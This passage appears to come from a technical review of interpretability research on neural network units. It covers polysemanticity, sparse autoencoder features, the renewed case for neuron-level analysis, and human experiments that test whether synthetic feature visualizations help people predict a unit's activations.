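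Yan and colleagues' results on CLIP are also mixed. A sparse autoencoder only slightly raised the similarity of the images that activate a feature, from 0.113 to 0.120, and lowered the corresponding score for text from 0.451 to 0.244. Another method, which trains non-negative features to match images with captions, improved both scores.

Single features often fail to match single concepts. Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on DINOv3's codes for ten kinds of image and used the F1 score to measure how well a feature picks out one kind. The score is 1 only if the feature is active on every image of that kind and no others. In one autoencoder, the best single feature for tench, a fish, scored 0.446, but requiring five features to be active at once raised the score to 0.768. Top-K autoencoders did better, and a single Top-K feature gave the best score overall for 12 of the 15 image and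 text concepts tested.

The same study found mismatches in a language model, where the intended concepts are easy to define. For each letter, the researchers looked for the most specific feature that was active on at least 70% of the words or word fragments starting with it. Only 5% of these features came close to matching their letter. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". One feature for "s" missed 682 items that start with that letter, and 306 of those activated a feature for the fragment "st" instead. Researchers call it absorption when a narrower feature takes over some of the cases that a broader one should cover. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists absorption among the causes of polysemanticity in learned features, though it accepts that neurons tend to be harder to interpret.

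### The renewed case for neurons

Some of the researchers who made mixed units famous have since changed their minds. Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the early GoogLeNet studies, argues in an informal essay of October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the field misread its classic evidence, including the unit for cat faces and the fronts of cars. He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a unit first learns to detect one pattern during training and then extends to related ones. For example, a language-model neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

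Cammarata's evidence from vision is a retrained GoogLeNet. Almost no units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in a version with later improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data. If this holds up, the "nonsensical collages" that Olah and colleagues saw in late layers may reflect one architecture's problems more than a general feature of image networks. But a unit can be easy to interpret and still have several facets. Someone who saw the finished "iy" neuron's responses but not its training history might reasonably count two or three concepts.

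*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compared two groups of neurons in a version of CLIP. Neurons with counterparts in other models had coherent top images, while those without counterparts often responded to a broader mixture. The paper cautions that the sample of images is too small to be conclusive on its own, although it is consistent with the paper's measurements of selectivity.

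Most of the recent evidence comes from language models. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these pathways into "modes". Most neurons had a single or dominant mode, though the researchers consider some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

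Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge a neuron by what it contributes to the output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", because the program is called John the Ripper. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions.

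### What counts as one concept

These estimates depend heavily on how a researcher defines a single concept. Cammarata says the 90% figure changes with how researchers treat weak activations and what they count as "one thing". Tigges and colleagues say much the same about labelling a neuron polysemantic, so they study its computational role first and the similarity of its inputs second.

Formal definitions of a concept also differ. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that can be recognized in different contexts, and allow for concepts that people have no words for. Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of examples. Under their definition, the images that activate a unit already form one of the model's concepts, and the unit is polysemantic only relative to human categories. Under either definition, the triangle unit would have one concept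 even if the word "triangle" didn't exist.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, identifies five criteria that researchers use to judge whether a unit has a single meaning: it responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, and can't be split into smaller components. A unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The paper argues that only two conditions define a single meaning: the unit corresponds to one variable that matters causally in the network's computation, and splitting it further wouldn't improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

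By that standard, both varied and coherent images are only indirect evidence of whether a unit is polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the GPT-2 neurons that detect a particular word responded largely regardless of which sense was meant. Someone who sorted such a neuron's inputs by meaning might call it polysemantic, even though sorting them by spelling would show a single concept.

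One causal test is simple for the ResNet-50 units because each class output is a weighted sum of the 2,048 channels in the second-to-last layer. If unit 1929 has substantial positive weights for both "lipstick" and "wild boar", silencing it will lower both outputs when those objects appear, and the unit would meet Barez and colleagues' causal condition for polysemanticity. If only the lipstick weight is substantial, the response to boars may be a by-product that the network hardly uses. The triangle unit could pass the same test for dogs and toy windmills, but whether these count as two concepts or one depends on whether the explanation is about objects or shapes.

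## Whether sets of images help people predict a unit

Researchers can test whether a set of images helps people predict a unit's behavior by showing someone the images, then asking which of two new photographs activates the unit more. This is easier to test than whether the unit has one concept or several, which depends partly on definitions. Several groups have run such prediction experiments since 2020. Most of their synthetic images came from an optimization with a diversity term, but no experiment measured the effect of diversity itself.

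### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first tests of this kind on hidden units. On each trial, a participant saw reference images for one channel of GoogLeNet and two new photographs, one that activated the channel strongly and one that activated it very weakly. The participant had to pick the one that activated it strongly, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method.

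The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 channels. The second had 23 participants, 13 of whom were not experts. It covered 80 channels and varied the number of references. The experts did no better than the others.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison online with 260 people and added another task. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a square patch over a different area, and judged which copy activated the channel more. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Someone who knows what causes a unit's response should be able to predict the effect of hiding that cause. Four groups of 50 people saw different reference images: nine synthetic images,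 nine photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important area. A fifth group of 50 saw no reference images.

| Experiment | References per trial | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 2020 | 9 strongest and 9 weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, 2020 | 1 strongest | 64% | 73% |
| Second experiment, 2020 | 9 strongest and 9 weakest | 72% | 91% |
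| Online repeat, 2021 | 9 strongest and 9 weakest | 65% | 84% |
| Covering task, 2021 | 9 strongest | 67% | 66–67% |

Synthetic images clearly help people choose between two photographs, but real photographs help more. Real photographs don't have this advantage in the covering task. This may be because people can do better in the first task by picking the photograph that looks more like the references overall, whereas both answers in the covering task come from the same photograph.

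People also learned little in the covering task. Participants without references were right 60% of the time, so the synthetic images added about seven percentage points. A strategy of always choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible would have scored 63%. Combining synthetic images and photographs worked no better than using either kind alone.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to nine networks, testing 767 units with more than 1,900 participants. Participants were about 80% accurate with photographs, and they did better with photographs than with synthetic images in all seven networks tested with both. The researchers left out synthetic images for the two vision transformers because they knew of no sound way to generate them.

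They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. Participants compared photographs from the 99th percentile of activation with photographs from the matching percentile at the low end, instead of the very strongest and weakest ones. Accuracy with synthetic references fell almost to chance, although a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the others.

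The references might have shown a different facet from the one in these photographs. The researchers argue against this because activations have a single smooth peak, with no separate bump for the strongest images. But a histogram of activations can't rule out several facets, because different facets can produce the same activation. In the sum unit u·x + v·x, for example, photographs containing only u and photographs containing only v both produce a response of 1. Sorting the answers by facet would show whether people failed mainly on photographs unlike any of the references.

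### The missing test of diversity

Borowski and colleagues used the diversity term only when participants saw more than one synthetic image of each type, so going from one synthetic image to nine changed both the number of images and how they were generated. The table's two conditions from the second experiment also differ because only one included weakly activating references. Accuracy rose by 8 points for synthetic images and 18 points for photographs, but it is unclear how much of either gain came from variety.

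Results for some individual channels suggest that variety can make a unit harder to predict. For one of the hardest channels, four of ten participants answered correctly with synthetic references, compared with nine of ten with photographs. Borowski and colleagues thought the variety of the synthetic images was partly responsible. Another channel responded to stripes in one direction, which was clear from the photographs, but the lines in the synthetic images seemed to run at random. The researchers suspected that the diversity term had contributed.

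The 2021 covering task used nine diverse images for everyone in the synthetic group, so it can't separate the two factors either. In the 2023 study, the researchers chose the weight of the diversity term separately for each unit:

1. Record the unit's strongest activation on any photograph in the dataset.
2. Optimize images without the diversity term and check that they exceed this activation.
3. Add the term with a weight of 1, and multiply the weight by ten until the images no longer reach the activation from step 1.
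4. Search between the last weight that worked and the first that failed, and keep the largest that works.

This rule may favour diversity too much. Borowski and colleagues found that synthetic images usually activated a GoogLeNet channel about ten times as strongly as the best photographs did. If a unit reaches 100 on an unrestricted synthetic image and 10 on its best photograph, the search can keep raising the diversity weight until the activation is close to 10. Cadena and colleagues would have stopped at 90. Some of the images that participants found unhelpful may therefore reflect the diversity term more than the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues generated images without this term in step 2, but they did not test participants with them.

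Diverse reference images should help people predict a unit when the test photographs cover more than one of its facets. Suppose a unit has two facets, equally common in the test photographs, and people choose correctly 90% of the time when the references show the photograph's facet and 50% when they don't. With one reference image, expected accuracy is 70%. It is still 70% with nine images from restarts that all reach that same facet, but rises to 90% with two images that cover both facets. If every test photograph came from the facet in the single image, expected accuracy would be 90% with all three sets, and the test would show no benefit from diversity.

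The published experiments may have been close to that last case. When Borowski and colleagues showed nine references of each type, the strongly activating test photograph always ranked between 91st and 110th among 50,000. The photographs that activate a unit most strongly can all belong to one facet, even if the unit has others.

An experiment that isolates diversity would need at least three groups of participants:

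- **One image:** optimized without a diversity term.
- **Nine restarts:** optimized separately from random starts, without the term.
- **Nine diverse images:** optimized together with the term, with each image keeping at least 90% of the maximum activation.

The difference between the first and second groups would measure the effect of the number of images, and the difference between the second and third would measure the effect of diversity. All groups should see the same weakly activating references, or none. The test photographs should come equally from each known facet, and the units should include some with only one facet, for which diversity should not help. With 130 people per group and nine trials each, as in the online repeat, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about two percentage points if the answers were independent. The experiment could detect an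 effect of five or six points but could easily miss a smaller one.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

People can choose correctly in the forced-choice task without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weakly activating references show corn, for example, they can reject the new photograph of corn. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this flaw in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

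When people saw a single strongly activating reference image, they had nothing to help them rule out wrong answers, whereas nine images of each type gave them plenty. Some of the improvement from one image to nine may therefore reflect elimination instead of better knowledge of the unit.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond. In the other, they described the feature in words. The analysis covered answers from 377 people about features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from six vision transformers. Participants were least accurate at locating DINOv2's features but most confident in their descriptions of them. People may therefore find a set of images clear and still misunderstand the feature.

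Everyone in that study saw one synthetic image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature responded, so the results don't show what any of these contributed. Other recent studies compared visualization methods rather than sets of images. Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL against earlier visualizations, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a covering task with class outputs that compared MACO with Olah and colleagues' method and with showing no images.

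Automated tests make it practical to compare more kinds of reference. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) asked a vision-language model which of two new photographs activates a feature more. They used 1,000 features per benchmark and chose pairs of photographs that were similar overall but activated the feature very differently, which makes it harder to rule out a photograph by its subject matter.

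Besides strongly activating photographs, Gu and colleagues sometimes gave the language model weakly activating ones, or reconstructions of a photograph with the feature turned down and up. Adding weakly activating photographs raised accuracy in all eight combinations of dataset and network, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Adding the reconstructions instead raised it in seven of the eight, by 0.5 to 2.8 points, and lowered it by 3.3 points in the other. A diversity term produces only images that activate the unit, so these results suggest that showing where the response stops could help more than another strongly activating image. However, a language model may use the images differently from a person.

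In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced participants with a measure of how similar images look, and their scores correlated well with human results. Researchers could use such scores to compare diverse and ordinary sets for thousands of units before recruiting participants. Covering more facets can raise the score if it uses only the reference image most similar to the new photograph, but can lower it if it averages over all the references.

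*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces computed measures of how clear a unit's example images are and whether they contain several distinct meanings. User studies supported these measures for example images. If the second measure were applied to a set of images optimized to be diverse, it would partly reflect the strength of the diversity term.

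### How networks process synthetic images

People might also learn little from synthetic images because the network processes them differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using GoogLeNet's class outputs. They compared the activations that a synthetic image of a class, such as crocodile, produces in each earlier layer with those that photographs of crocodiles produce there. They scaled the similarity s as

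(s − s_different)/(s_same − s_different),

where s_same is the average similarity between photographs of the same class and s_different is the average between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that the synthetic crocodile resembles crocodile photographs as much as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of a flower or a pizza does.

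The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the network, then rose. The researchers concluded that synthetic images and photographs reach the same class output largely along different paths. The early layers are weaker evidence for this than the middle ones, because even two photographs of crocodiles may have little in common in the early layers. For example, if s_same were 0.42 and s_different 0.40, a change of 0.01 in s would move the score by half its range.

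Adding more images doesn't solve this problem if they all come from the same kind of optimization. Nine synthetic images of crocodiles in different poses could all be processed along an unusual path through the network. Changing the optimization method is more promising. For example, VITAL's images should score higher because VITAL matches them to photographs layer by layer.

Geirhos and colleagues also looked for channels that never respond to photographs. In ResNet-50, 156 channels, or 0.69%, had zero activation on every image in ImageNet's training set. The optimized images for these channels looked as meaningful as those for other channels. Even a hundred varied images for such a channel would not help explain how the network classifies photographs. Checking its activations on the dataset would immediately show that it never responds to them.

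Even for an active unit, the images show only what drives it, not how later layers use its output. Geirhos and colleagues cite an older network model in which some units looked like edge detectors, but their outgoing connections showed that they helped determine whether a shaded surface was convex or concave. They also showed that altering a network can make its visualizations misleading while hardly changing its accuracy on photographs.

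### What the strongest images can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues proved limits on what anyone can infer about a unit from the two images that activate it most and least, even with the exact activation for each. If activations range from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 for every new image is never wrong by more than 0.5, and no method using the two images can guarantee a smaller error for every neural network. They also proved that no such method can guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, a question that resembles the forced-choice task.

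The same two limits apply to much simpler functions, including some linear ones. For example, a unit might compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two pixels with values between 0 and 1, where both weights are positive and add up to 1. The image (1, 1) always activates it most and (0, 0) always activates it least, so seeing these two images doesn't help someone predict whether its response to (1, 0), which equals w₁, is 0.1 or 0.9.

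Adding a third image solves the problem for this unit. If the set also contains (1, 0) with an activation of 0.9, then w₁ is 0.9 and w₂ is 0.1, and these weights determine the unit's response to every other image. The image without its activation would not be enough, which is a good reason to print the activation beside every image in a set.

Extra images help less when the unit is nonlinear. If we know that its response can't change by more than L for each unit of distance between images, then an image x at distance d from a known image x₁ satisfies

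a(x₁) − Ld ≤ a(x) ≤ a(x₁) + Ld.

With L = 2 and a(x₁) = 0.9, any image within 0.1 of x₁ has an activation of at least 0.7. At a distance of 0.5, the lower limit is −0.1, which is uninformative if the unit's activation is never negative. A larger set covers more of these neighbourhoods, but the activations between them remain unknown. Without a limit such as L, no finite set of images can guarantee anything about the activation of a new image.

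These are worst-case results, and people do beat chance, because trained units are not arbitrary functions. Geirhos and colleagues found weak evidence that simpler units are easier to understand: people predicted a unit better when the first steps of its optimization path were straighter, with an absolute correlation of 0.36. Over all 512 steps, the correlation was only 0.13 and no longer statistically significant.

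### Checks for a set of visualizations

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* notes that there is still no accepted measure of how well people can interpret such images. Even so, a researcher can test whether a particular set is trustworthy.

**Activation** is the unit's response to each finished image, measured without the diversity term. It is best reported both as a share of the highest response found by ordinary optimization and as a multiple of the response to the best photograph. In the example above, an image that activates the unit at 30 produces three times the response of the best photograph but only 30% of the maximum. The share shows how much activation was lost to diversity, and the multiple shows how far the response lies outside the unit's usual range.

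Researchers can set some photographs aside before looking at the synthetic images, then ask people to use those images to predict which photographs activate the unit. The test should include moderate activations as well as extreme ones, and pair photographs that look alike, as Gu and colleagues did. A second group should do the same task with images made for another unit, because people can score well above 50% through elimination and general knowledge. A third group should see the photographs that activate the unit most strongly, since synthetic images have so far rarely helped people more than these do. Controls at a matched distance, like those Ding and colleagues used, provide a further test of any claim that the unit tolerates a particular change.

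Researchers can test whether a facet recurs by generating the whole set again from several random seeds. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* uses five fixed seeds for each feature. Researchers can then match each image to the most similar one in the new set, using a different measure of similarity from the one in the diversity term, and compare the match with images made for other units. A facet that appears in only one run of five needs more evidence. Recurrence isn't proof, because an artifact of the diversity term, such as added eyes, can appear in every run. A sparse autoencoder's features may not recur when the autoencoder is retrained. When Colin and colleagues retrained theirs from a different seed, the share of original features with a close match ranged from 50.1% for CLIP to 83.7% for DINOv2.

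A researcher can check whether a synthetic set covers a unit's known facets by grouping the photographs that activate the unit strongly and counting how many groups have a counterpart in the set. If four varied synthetic images for GoogLeNet's unit 55 showed cats and foxes but no car, the set would have missed a facet that appears in the unit's photographs. It also helps to test the method on an artificial unit whose facets are known, such as the larger of the "school bus" and "tabby cat" class outputs after scaling both to the same maximum. A method that keeps returning buses in different colours has missed the cat facet, even though its images vary.
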